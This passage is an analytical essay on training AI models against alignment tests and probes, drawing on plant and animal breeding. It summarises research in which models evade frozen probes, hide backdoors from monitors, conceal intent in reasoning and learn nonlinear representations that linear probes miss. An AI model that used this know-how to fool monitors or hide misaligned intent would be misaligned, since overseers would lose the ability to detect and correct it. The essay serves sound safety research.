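Now suppose the developer adds a penalty for failing the test to the training loss. MacDermott assumes that the test is easy to circumvent, meaning that a slight change to the weights of any misaligned model that fails would make it pass while leaving it misaligned. If training makes that change, nearly all 1,000 models pass but still only 100 are aligned, so the chance that a passing model is aligned is back to about 10 percent.

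The 50 percent follows from arithmetic, but MacDermott acknowledges that the 10 percent is a judgement about gradient descent. Training may never reach a misaligned model that passes the test, even if one is close by. If the rest of the loss favours the failing version by ten units, a one-unit penalty will change little. The penalty also acts throughout training, so early on it might push some runs towards an aligned model instead.

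MacDermott illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops passers-by and asks them to translate a sentence. Bob sets the same test but announces it on a poster beforehand, so people who speak no French look up the translation. Bob's candidates cheat because they want the money, but gradient descent can change a neural network to pass a test even if the network has no motive to cheat.

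How well rejection works depends on how many ideas work and how well the test separates aligned models from misaligned ones. If one idea in 100 works and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a passing model has a 2 percent chance of being aligned. Adding a second test as good as the first, with independent errors, would raise the original 50 percent chance to 90 percent, but would require about 11 training runs for each model that passes both.

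### When training on the test does better

A published reply to MacDermott rewrites the calculation in odds:

$$\frac{P(A \mid T)}{P(\bar{A} \mid T)} = \frac{P(T \mid A)}{P(T \mid \bar{A})} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(\bar{A})}$$

where $\bar{A}$ means "misaligned". The first factor on the right is how many times likelier an aligned model is to pass, and the second is the odds that a model is aligned before anyone tests it. In the example they are 9 and 1/9, which gives even odds.

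Training on the test can change both factors. MacDermott's argument is about the first, which falls to 1 if aligned and misaligned models become equally likely to pass. The reply points out that the same training may also produce more aligned models. If the test has become uninformative, the final chance is simply the share of models that are aligned, so training on the test beats rejection only if it lifts that share from 10 percent to more than 50. A test that keeps some of its value lowers the bar:

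| How many times likelier aligned models are to pass, after training | Share of aligned models needed to match rejection |
|---|---|
| 9 (test undamaged) | 10% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 1 (test uninformative) | 50% |
| 0.5 (test misleading) | 67% |

The last row can occur if the test rewards the wrong thing. For example, a developer who penalizes admitted mistakes may favour a dishonest model that admits none over an honest model that reports a few.

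Training might lift the share that far if a model's values become hard to change at some point while its ability to fool tests keeps growing, which the reply suggests may happen. A test that a finished model would fool easily might then still be useful on a weak one, early enough to steer the model's final values. This is plausible, but the reply supports it with an imagined training plan, not an experiment. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* adds that developers already train on proxies, such as people's ratings of answers, and that the resulting models mostly behave well. That is some evidence for training on proxies in general, but it doesn't show what happens to a test of hidden motives.

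Cost also favours training on the test. In the example, a developer who can afford only two runs has a 33 percent chance of getting at least one model that passes. If neither model passes, the developer may end up using one that failed, and the outcome then depends on the share of aligned models rather than the quality of the test.

Developers can also train on some tests and keep others for evaluation, as *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recommends. This works less well when the two sets of tests miss the same models. If a model is trained against a frozen probe, a new probe fitted afterwards is at best a partly independent check, because it may miss the same things as the old one.

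### Training ideas that fail together

MacDermott's calculation treats each training idea as an independent draw with a one-in-ten chance. Readers objected that real ideas would probably succeed or fail together, since they come from the same small research community and usually produce similar systems.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that there is a 10 percent chance that alignment is easy and every idea on the list works, and a 90 percent chance that it is hard and none do. If the first model passes, the chance that it is aligned is 50 percent, as before. But a failure is nine times as likely if alignment is hard, so if the first model fails and the second passes, the chance that the second is aligned is only 10 percent. After two failures and a pass, the chance that the third is aligned is about 1 percent. If the ideas were independent, a model that passed would have a 50 percent chance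 of being aligned however many had failed before it.

In this extreme case, a developer who keeps training new models until one passes will get an aligned model 10 percent of the time, which is no better than in MacDermott's account of training on the test. Rejection helps only if the candidates differ in the property that matters. Breeders face the same limit, since the breeder's equation gives no gain when the genetic standard deviation is zero, but inheritance under Mendel's rules produces new differences in every generation. Nothing comparable guarantees that a list of training ideas contains a good one.

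According to the reply, developers should therefore use failed runs to learn which ideas are bad, instead of drawing again from the same list. That is sensible, but test results then begin to shape the next candidates. MacDermott concedes that developers already use validation scores this way, choosing their next attempt based on the last.

### How much selection a breeder applies

One can put a number on selection by asking how unlikely the result would be by chance. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* takes the probability that a random pick would be at least as good, and defines the optimization as

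$$\text{bits} = \log_2 \frac{1}{\text{probability}}$$

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of achieving the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so a random outcome would do as well with probability 1/4, which corresponds to two bits of optimisation. Keeping the best 10 of 100 candidates, as the breeder does in the maize simulation, amounts to $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits per cycle. Rejecting the 82 percent of models that fail MacDermott's test amounts to about 2.5 bits.

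This is the same quantity as the drift that AI researchers measure when they optimize a language model, apart from the base of the logarithm. *A Bayesian Decision Theory Approach for Genomic Selection* also uses this kind of divergence, to compare candidates with the parents a breeder would ideally have. For true values that follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proves that a drift of $K$, in natural logarithms, can raise the average by at most

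$$\sigma\sqrt{2K}$$

Keeping the top tenth of candidates makes $K$ equal to 2.3, which limits the gain to 2.15 standard deviations. The breeder would gain 1.755 standard deviations with a perfect score and about 1.23 with an accuracy of 0.7.

The amount of data sets a second limit. If people have compared $M$ pairs of answers, all relevant to the question, the gain cannot exceed $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2M)}$, however hard the developer optimizes. This limit is 3.8 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by little more than a third.

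Repeated selection can gain more than a single selection that uses the same total number of bits, because the limit on each selection grows only with the square root of $K$. In the Wageningen simulation, the best fifth or so of each sex became parents for 50 generations. Each generation supplied 2.3 bits, or 116 in total. Applying all 116 bits at once would mean picking the best of about $10^{35}$ candidates, and by the formula would gain at most 12.7 standard deviations. With additive gene effects, the simulated breeders gained 29.4. Each round had its own limit of about 1.8 standard deviations, and the next round started from the improved population, with new combinations of genes to choose from.

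*Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) proves a limit on how fast selection can build up information in a genome, measured in bits per generation. Selection must also maintain that information, which genetic drift and mutation erode. The paper finds that selection builds up and maintains information most efficiently when it acts weakly on each gene, as it does for traits that depend on many small effects.

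The bits also measure selection on the score, not the goal. In the thirtieth cycle of the maize simulation, the breeder still applied 3.3 bits of selection, but because the score's accuracy was about 0.1, the plants' true values rose by only 0.18 standard deviations.

Breeding falls between MacDermott's two cases. Recombination and mutation produce each new genotype independently of the score, as in rejection. But the parents were selected for their scores in the previous round, so the score affects which genes can recombine.

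### From one-off rejection to gradients

Optimization methods differ in how much information about the predictor reaches the next candidate. Four of them form a rough ladder:

| Method | What the predictor returns | What shapes the next candidate |
|---|---|---|
| One-off rejection | Pass or fail for a finished model | Nothing; the next run starts afresh |
| Repeated selection | A rank for each candidate | Inheritance from the winners, plus blind variation |
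| Reward-based training | A number for each answer | An update that makes high-scoring answers more likely |
| Gradients through the probe | The effect of every activation on the score | An update aimed at the score itself |

One-off rejection gives the optimizer no information about the predictor that could be used in later training. A misaligned model that passes does so by luck, and the next training run is no more likely to produce another one that passes.

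Repeated selection makes whatever raises the score more common in the population, even where the predictor is wrong. If the marker equation overestimates the value of a piece of chromosome, more animals carry that piece in each generation.

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) applied repeated selection to simulated AI models. Each model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has a true value and a separate effect on an alignment test. Models that do well on the test leave more copies. The average test score reached 0.70 under strong selection without mutation, and 0.96 when random mutations swapped in new beliefs. True value didn't improve. With mutation, it was −0.058 under the weakest selection and −0.083 under the strongest. Runs in a similar setting varied enough that this drop could be chance.

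Much of this result follows from how Eicher set up the simulation. Beneficial and deceptive beliefs had the same average effect on the test, so selection had little basis for preferring the beneficial ones. Still, the simulation shows that blind variation is enough to raise a score far above what the initial candidates could reach. Eicher also tried changing the test as the population evolved, roughly as a breeder re-estimates marker effects. New questions alone lowered true value by 0.060, but true value rose by 0.122 when new questions were combined with mutation and a test that became steadily better at tracking true value. Retraining a predictor helps little unless the new version is better at separating good candidates from bad.

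Reward-based training gives the optimizer one score per answer, but the model can generalize from those scores. The number-puzzle model learned a methodical style that the probe scored highly, then used it everywhere. A breeder's population can't generalize this way, because a high-scoring gene in one calf doesn't make similar genes appear in another.

What the model learns also depends on which ways of evading detection are still rewarded. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes how Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to hide backdoors in computer code from monitors. The model used its written reasoning to devise subtler backdoors when the monitor received only the finished code, and learned to argue that the backdoor was harmless when the monitor read the reasoning. When Anthropic used both monitors together, reasoning no longer helped the model succeed without alerting the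 monitor that read it.

Gradients through a probe give the optimizer far more information than scores do. If a model's activation vector has 4,000 entries, one backward pass computes how the score would respond to a small change in each entry. Finding this out from scores alone would require changing the entries one at a time and scoring the result 4,000 times.

The ladder ranks methods by information, but the damage they do may not follow the same order. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda says he doesn't know how much harder a probe is to break without gradients. One commenter guesses that rewards do more damage than gradients, because gradients would find a trick that defeats one particular probe, while rewards would teach the model a broader way to avoid triggering detectors, which would carry over to other probes. In the reward-hacking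 experiment described earlier, gradients did more harm, at least to the original probe. Nobody has compared the two across many probes with the amount of optimization held equal.

Holding it equal is difficult. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning drifts further than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same improvement, and further before the true score starts to fall. The same amount of drift therefore has different effects under the two methods. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* concludes that optimizing a reward resembles choosing among independent draws from a normal distribution, and its formula fits the data closely. But its experiments used best-of-n sampling and a method that reweights answers from an unchanged model. Neither method uses the score to change how new answers are generated, so the resemblance may not extend to the upper half of the ladder.

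### Whether the reward can change what the probe reads

Steven Byrnes agrees in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) that rewarding a language model for its probe scores is almost certainly a bad idea, because training can change the activations the probe reads. But he thinks human brains do something similar without the same failure. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away. Some part of the brain must therefore read a learned belief and turn it into a reward.

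Byrnes explains this by distinguishing beliefs from desires. He thinks the brain stores them separately, and that prediction errors correct beliefs while rewards change desires. He models desires as a score that the brain assigns to each thought or plan. For example, the belief that a friend is suffering produces an unpleasant signal, but the signal doesn't directly rewrite the belief. In an ordinary language model, a training signal does directly change what the model represents, because the same weights hold both that and what the model tends to do.

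On 13 February 2026 Byrnes added a correction. Suppose a probe for deception feeds into the reward, and the system already has two deceptive plans, one that triggers the probe and one that does not. The belief updates don't push the system towards the undetected plan, and wouldn't create it if it didn't exist. But if the system happens to try that plan, the reward will make it more common. A plan that partly avoids the probe could also get a slightly higher reward than one that doesn't avoid it at all, so the system could move step by step towards full evasion. Byrnes still considers this arrangement much less obviously doomed than training an ordinary language model on a probe.

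One reader suggested a simpler explanation for compassion, that people don't distort their beliefs about others' feelings because they need those beliefs to be accurate for many purposes. Byrnes answered that the beliefs could stay accurate while the reward system stops detecting them. Something similar happened in the bird classifier, whose representation of the background moved to a direction that the penalty didn't cover.

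It isn't clear how to build such a separation into a language model. One suggestion is to apply the probe's rewards only to the weights responsible for desires, but nobody knows whether a language model has such weights or could be trained to have them without becoming less capable. Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model, as in the lie-detector experiment and at Goodfire, provides part of the separation because training doesn't change the copy.

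In breeding, a calf's score can't change the markers from which the laboratory calculated it, unless someone edits them. Byrnes's correction still applies, because selection on the old equation spreads a favourable marker even after recombination has, by chance, separated it from its causal variant.

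## What the cases share and whether the missing adversary misleads

In the breeding cases, breeders use the predictor's score to choose which animals or plants become parents, but the score almost never shapes the new candidates, whereas in most of the AI cases it does shape them. In the table, "adversarial without intent" means that a failure counts as adversarial only under a definition that does not require an agent with goals.

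| Case | Main Goodhart type | Directed variation | Competing reward | True outcome measured again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked young bulls | Regressional | No | No | Yes, in daughters |
| One equation for 30 maize cycles | Mostly none | No | No | Not used |
| Gene effects that change | Extremal | No | No | Yes, if recording continues |
| Rare alleles lost | Score omits long-term value | No | No | Too late |
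| Edited marker (invented) | Causal | Yes | No | Yes, in milk |
| Neglected traits | Extremal, if correlations shift | No | No | Only if recorded |
| Caged hens | Score omits harm to others | No | Weak at most | Yes, for the whole cage |
| Natural selection against the breeder | Regressional | No | Weak | Yes, in daughters |
| Favoured cows | Adversarial | No | Yes | Yes, in other herds |
| Discarding models that fail a test | Regressional | No | No | No |
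| Toxicity penalty | Adversarial without intent | Yes, gradients | Yes | Yes, by a text classifier |
| Lie detector with an exploring model | Adversarial without intent | Yes, rewards | Yes | Yes, by a judge with the facts |
| Penalty on written reasoning | Adversarial without intent | Yes, rewards | Yes | Yes, in the solutions |
| Rewarded self-correction | Little sign of any | Yes, rewards | No | Yes, by web search |
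| Correctness probe for number puzzles | Causal and extremal | Yes, rewards | No | Yes, by a program |
| Bluffing logic model | None, probe not targeted | No | No | Yes, by a program |
| Bird classifier | Adversarial without intent | Yes, gradients | Yes | Yes, on labelled photographs |

Among the breeding cases, only the invented marker edit has directed variation, and only the favoured cows involve a strong competing reward. No case has both, so the breeding cases cannot show how well a predictor would work under the combination. They are also weak evidence about why predictors fail differently in breeding and AI training, because the two fields differ in many other ways that could explain it.

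### What a network can do that a calf cannot

A calf's DNA stays the same for life, so it cannot change to score better on a marker panel, but training can change how a network represents a property. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the site Astral Codex Ten, describes a developer who wants a race-blind model and punishes it for using the concept of race while rewarding it for completing tasks. The model can avoid the punishment if training rotates the concept to a new direction or disperses it.

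Fel and colleagues work out how fast this happens in a small linear network. They erase the direction that represents an unwanted feature $x_\bullet$ and let training continue. The weights $W_\bullet$ that write the feature into the activations then change at the rate

$$\dot{W}_\bullet = -(Pw)\,E(\delta\, x_\bullet)$$

where $Pw$ is the part of the output's reading direction that the erasure leaves in place, and $\delta$ is how fast the loss changes with the output. The average of $\delta x_\bullet$ measures how much the network's remaining errors have to do with the missing feature. If the feature would help with the task, the network starts rebuilding it immediately, along a direction that the output already reads. If it would not help, the average is zero and nothing grows back.

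This term quantifies a competing reward, and breeding has no equivalent. A marker separates from its causal variant at the recombination rate $c$, whether or not that would raise anyone's score.

Training a model with gradients through a probe can make the probe unreliable even when nothing rewards the unwanted behaviour. Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, trained two chat models that readily answered harmful requests. The loss penalized activations on the harmful side of a probe, and a second term kept the models close to their original behaviour on ordinary requests. With a frozen probe, the penalty fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1.

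The models had evaded the probe through a simple shift that moved the activations for harmful and harmless answers together to the side the probe counted as safe. A new probe could still tell them apart. The toxicity experiment described earlier could not show whether gradients or the competing reward mattered more, but this result suggests that gradients can be enough. It does not perfectly separate the two factors, because the term that preserved ordinary behaviour may have slightly favoured general compliance. A developer could have noticed the problem by checking the probe's average score on harmless text, which should not have changed much.

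A population can evolve to evade a measurement over many generations, though a single calf cannot. One forum post describes a hypothetical robot that measures activity in the amygdala, a brain region involved in anger, and removes the angriest half of humanity whenever the population passes a million. People would become calmer at first, but evolution would eventually produce anger in a region that the robot doesn't measure. If the robot selected only once and evolution then stopped, people really would be calmer. The post concludes that developers should not train a model for capabilities after training it on its internals, because the later training would bring back bad behaviour from whatever had escaped detection.

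Like breeding, the robot's method is repeated selection without directed variation. The method fails because anger remains useful. Suppose a breeder selects hens on their own egg counts, which aggression raises, minus a penalty based on a marker score for aggression. The score has an accuracy of 0.7, so it captures 49 percent of the genetic variance in aggression and misses 51 percent. Each unit of aggression adds one point to a hen's total through extra eggs, each unit on the marker score subtracts two, and the hens differ in nothing else. The part of aggression that the score captures then lowers a hen's total by one point per unit, and the part it misses raises it by one.

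If the breeder keeps the top tenth, the chosen hens' marker scores average 0.86 standard deviations below the mean, but the part of their aggression that the score misses averages 0.90 above it. The hens appear much calmer but are slightly more aggressive. A competing reward and an incomplete predictor are enough to cause this, even though nothing re-encodes the trait and the score doesn't shape any hen's genes. Breeders have largely avoided this failure because they mostly use marker scores to increase traits they already reward, and seldom to suppress a trait that another part of their programme rewards.

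### Failures that need no opponent

Predictors can also lose accuracy when nobody trains against them. *The Probe Went Silent* (2026), by the blogger bigsnarfdude, reports that deception probes from an experiment by the research group FAR.AI started with an AUROC of 0.991 but averaged 0.376 after unrelated training. When FAR.AI's researchers did train models against a detector, some models became honest, some deceived openly, and others evaded the detector through either what they wrote or their activations.

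As with the maize equation, a drop in a probe's accuracy is evidence of evasion only if it is larger than the drop that would have happened anyway.

Some probes still work after a good deal of further training. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests on the successors of four base models. A probe fitted on a base model still worked, unchanged, on a reasoning model made from that base model by *distillation* (training on another model's answers), even though the representation of harmfulness had rotated.

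Several AI failures can also be explained without hidden misbehaviour. In Libon and colleagues' experiment, one trained model answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". The answer was harmless, but at the checkpoints the researchers selected, at most 1 percent of responses were explicit refusals, and much of the rest was garbled. The probe penalized harmful content without specifying what a good answer would be. A related problem arose when Fel and colleagues rewarded low harmfulness as measured on a frozen copy of the model. With enough training, the answers became long moralizing passages or repeated refusals.

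Breeders' remedies address failures that can occur without an adversary. Breeders shrink predictions to allow for noise, check the top-ranked animals separately, re-estimate marker effects, add neglected traits to the index and keep unselected control lines. An AI developer could use a version of each. But breeders did not develop any of these remedies for candidates that change in response to the score, and most of them would do little if a model's representation had changed so that a probe could no longer detect it.

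Most of the AI cases also lack an opponent with intentions. Fel and colleagues call the loss of a probe *circumvention* rather than the more common "obfuscation" to avoid attributing intentions to the training algorithm. The breeding precedent therefore misleads more because cattle's genes do not respond to the score and breeders rarely reward what the score is supposed to prevent than because cattle have no wish to deceive.

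### The dispute over training on internals

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky stated the best-known objection to training on a model's internals. He argued that training against a detector of misaligned thoughts partly favours aligned thoughts and partly favours misaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. He concluded that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." His argument leaves open how much of each effect to expect, and the experiments suggest that this varies greatly with the method.

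Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) turned the objection into a rule that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on how the model produced it or on any tool for analysing that process, because they use such tools to detect misbehaviour. He was responding to OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), which found that penalizing "bad thoughts" in a model's written reasoning left most of the misbehaviour in place and taught the model to hide its intent. With little optimization, though, adding the reasoning monitor to the reward produced a more capable model that cheated no more than before. The model learned to fool the monitor only later in training.

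Mowshowitz also worries about indirect pressure. If developers use a monitor to find and close loopholes in training tasks, the loopholes that the monitor misses remain. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that this could exert a slight evolutionary pressure, but had found no evidence of it. The breeding record probably applies more directly to this pressure than to gradients through a probe, because the monitor influences what survives without shaping each update. In the maize simulation, selecting on the predictor reduced its accuracy only slightly more than selecting on true values did. But a model can get more reward by exploiting loopholes, and the maize simulation had no such competing reward.

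Neel Nanda argued in 2026 that this research is reasonable. He points out that all training optimizes some proxy for good behaviour. Developers accept this for a model's outputs, and he sees no fundamental reason why internals should be different. Whether they are is an empirical question. He also doubts that interpretability tools are reliable enough yet to serve as the final test that critics want to protect. He argues that gradient descent usually takes the easiest route, so a penalty on internals only has to be harder to evade than the desired behaviour is to learn.

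Another view in the 2026 debate is that the risk depends on how easily a model can hide a feature without harming its thinking, and on how strongly training rewards the feature. It is therefore better to train on a probe that reads a feature the model's thinking depends on than on one that reads something incidental. The view's proponent thinks few people who train on probes can explain why the features they probe would be hard to hide.

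Genetics makes this distinction between markers and causal variants. A marker has no effect of its own, so an animal loses nothing when the marker separates from its causal variant, but a causal variant can't separate from its own effect. The probes tested so far look more like markers, because pushing activations along the probe's direction did not reliably help the number-puzzle model and had almost no effect on Gemma's lies. That evidence is weak, but developers could run such tests before choosing a probe to train on.

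Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* likens ordinary training to selective breeding, and training guided by interpretability to genetic engineering, which is more precise. The comparison is apt, but precision helps only if the engineer knows which variants are causal. Editing a marker that is only correlated with milk yield won't increase the yield, even if the edit is exact.

In response to the critics, Goodfire proposes training with one set of tools and testing with another. Training needs tools that use little compute, such as probes, but a single evaluation before release can use slow, thorough ones. Goodfire concedes that the tools may rest on the same assumptions about how models represent things, which would make the test less independent. A participant in the discussion of *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* similarly argues that training on one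 probe ruins that probe but leaves uncorrelated ones useful. This is plausible for the simple evasion that Libon and colleagues observed, where a new probe on the same layer worked.

### Refitting a probe and retraining a marker equation

Breeders can retrain a marker equation every generation without making later prediction much harder, because chromosomes do not reorganize in response. Selection does make prediction slightly harder by using up the variation that the equation captures best, as it did in the barley simulation. But where selection has fixed a favourable allele, the loss of variation is the result the breeder wanted.

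Nanda is more worried about refitting a probe during training, for example every 100 steps, than about using a frozen one. A new probe can probably still read a model that evades a frozen probe. If developers keep refitting the probe and training against each version, they may end up with a model that has no easily probed representation left. He expects refitting would probably also make the training more effective, so developers would have a reason to do it.

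Training seems to work better when researchers update the probes after every step. Libon and colleagues found that updated probes reduced harmfulness much further than frozen ones. When Fel and colleagues repeated the method on the same kinds of model, harmfulness fell from about 0.70 to 0.16 in one and from 0.71 to 0.19 in the other. In a separate experiment on honesty, Libon and colleagues raised a reasoning model's score from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe.

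So far, the models have also remained readable. The direction of the updated probes rotated by up to 90 degrees, which means that the final probe could have nothing in common with the first. Yet new linear probes, fitted from scratch after training, did about as well as on the original models:

| Training | Measure | Original probe, before | Original probe, after | New linear probe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
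| Harmfulness, 50 updates | AUROC | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |
| Harmfulness, 400 updates | AUROC | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.83–0.87 |
| Cheating in a number game, 150 updates | Balanced accuracy | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |

These figures come from Fel and colleagues' runs that passed gradients through the probe. In the 50-update runs, the original probe failed whether or not the researchers refitted the probe used for training. After 400 updates, a nonlinear probe did only 0.02 to 0.04 better than a linear one, so there is little sign that information had moved into a more complicated form. Wehner and Fritz also found that probes retrained after their toxicity experiments regained high accuracy.

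Libon and colleagues found one possible exception. When they discarded the probe after each update and fitted a new one from scratch, some of the later layers became harder to read, but the best layer was still about as readable as before. Their runs were short, with 50 updates for harmfulness and 30 for honesty.

Fel and colleagues produced the outcome Nanda fears, though in a much smaller network. They trained it on a task where an unwanted feature was useful, erased the direction that represented the feature, and repeated the erasure at regular intervals. The network could reach an accuracy of about 0.81 with the feature and 0.65 without it.

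| | Erasure every 20 steps or more | Erasure every 10 steps or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in the feature that a linear probe explains | 90–93% | At most 1.4% |
| Accuracy just after a new erasure | About 0.50 | 0.80 |

With slow erasure, the network rebuilt a linear representation of the feature each time. A linear probe could read it, and removing it hurt performance badly. With frequent erasure, a linear representation had no time to form, and the network slowly learned to use a nonlinear one instead. A linear probe then found almost nothing, but a nonlinear probe explained 99 percent of the variance, and accuracy of 0.80 shows that the network was still using the feature nearly as well as possible.

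The nonlinear representation multiplies the unwanted feature by a permitted one. Suppose each feature is either 1 or −1. For each value of the unwanted feature, the product is positive as often as it is negative, so a linear probe can't detect the unwanted feature from the product alone. A later layer that also has the permitted feature can multiply the product by it to recover the unwanted feature exactly. Fel and colleagues found that an approximate version of this product was present before they repeated the erasure. Frequent erasure strengthened it and trained the next layer to use it.

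This result shows that the danger is possible, but it comes from a single run of a toy network, and erasing a direction is more drastic than penalizing a probe's score. In the language-model experiments, Libon and colleagues refitted their probes often, but their training didn't reward harmful answers. The number game did reward cheating, but the researchers kept the probe's direction fixed. The toy network had both frequent refitting and an unwanted feature that was useful. A long language-model run with both, tested afterwards with linear and nonlinear probes, would be much better evidence about Nanda's worry than any of these experiments alone.

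Until then, a moderate refitting schedule looks safer than either extreme. In the bird classifier, recomputing the background direction every 50 steps kept pace with the network and raised accuracy on the worst combination from about 85 to 95 percent. The speed of re-encoding depends on the learning rate and on how much the task would gain from the feature, so a schedule that works for one model or training run may be too slow or too fast for another.

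### Measuring the truth again

Breeders and AI researchers also refit on different data. A breeder who retrains an equation adds new animals with new milk records. Libon and colleagues read new activations, but from the same labelled texts they had used for the first probe. A breeder doing the same would reread the animals' DNA and keep the old milk records.

This is reasonable for harmful text, since bomb-making instructions remain harmful whichever model reads them. The approach also lets a developer refit after every step, while a dairy breeder waits years for new records. But whether a statement is a lie depends on the beliefs of the model making it. Old transcripts of lies show how the changed model represents someone else's deception, which may differ from how it represents its own.

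A probe can detect instructed lies very well and still be a mediocre guide to lies that nobody asked for, much as a marker equation fitted in one breed may predict poorly in another. In Libon and colleagues' honesty experiment, after training, new probes fitted on examples in which a model had been told to deceive separated honest from dishonest answers with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. On a test in which models come under pressure to contradict beliefs they have stated elsewhere, such probes had an AUROC of 0.73 for the original model and 0.69 to 0.72 for the trained ones. The figure was low from the start, and training hardly changed it.

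In nearly every AI case in the table, researchers could measure the true outcome again because they had chosen tasks with known answers. Mowshowitz notes that outside such experiments a true measure of cheating may be impossible to construct, in which case developers would not know that a model had learned to fool their monitor.

Dairy breeders have a better safeguard because they can measure how much milk a bull's daughters produce, and the marker equation does not affect that measurement. The safeguard covers only traits that someone records, but for those traits, the daughters of a bull with an inflated score will eventually perform worse than predicted.

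The closest equivalent for a model's intentions is to watch what it does later. This works if a misaligned model misbehaves openly or leaves traces that people can find. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that it is unreliable for a system that understands its situation, because such a system can choose its visible behaviour to mislead observers. He is writing about very capable future systems, but reviewers' ordinary mistakes cause a similar problem now. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 lies and label the other 40 honest, a probe refitted on their labels learns to treat lies like those 40 as honest. Refitting more often would reproduce the error more faithfully. Dairy evaluations have the same weakness when retraining absorbs the effects of better feed.

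Developers can deliberately create some new ground truth. They can give a model private information, so they know which of its answers are false, or train a model to have a known hidden goal and check whether their probes find it. They can also compare what a model states under pressure with what it states when nothing depends on the answer, as the honesty test does. Each method provides new labels from the current model, which is what breeders get from a new generation of daughters. But the labels cover only situations the developers arranged, so a probe can pass without being tested on motives they did not think to plant.
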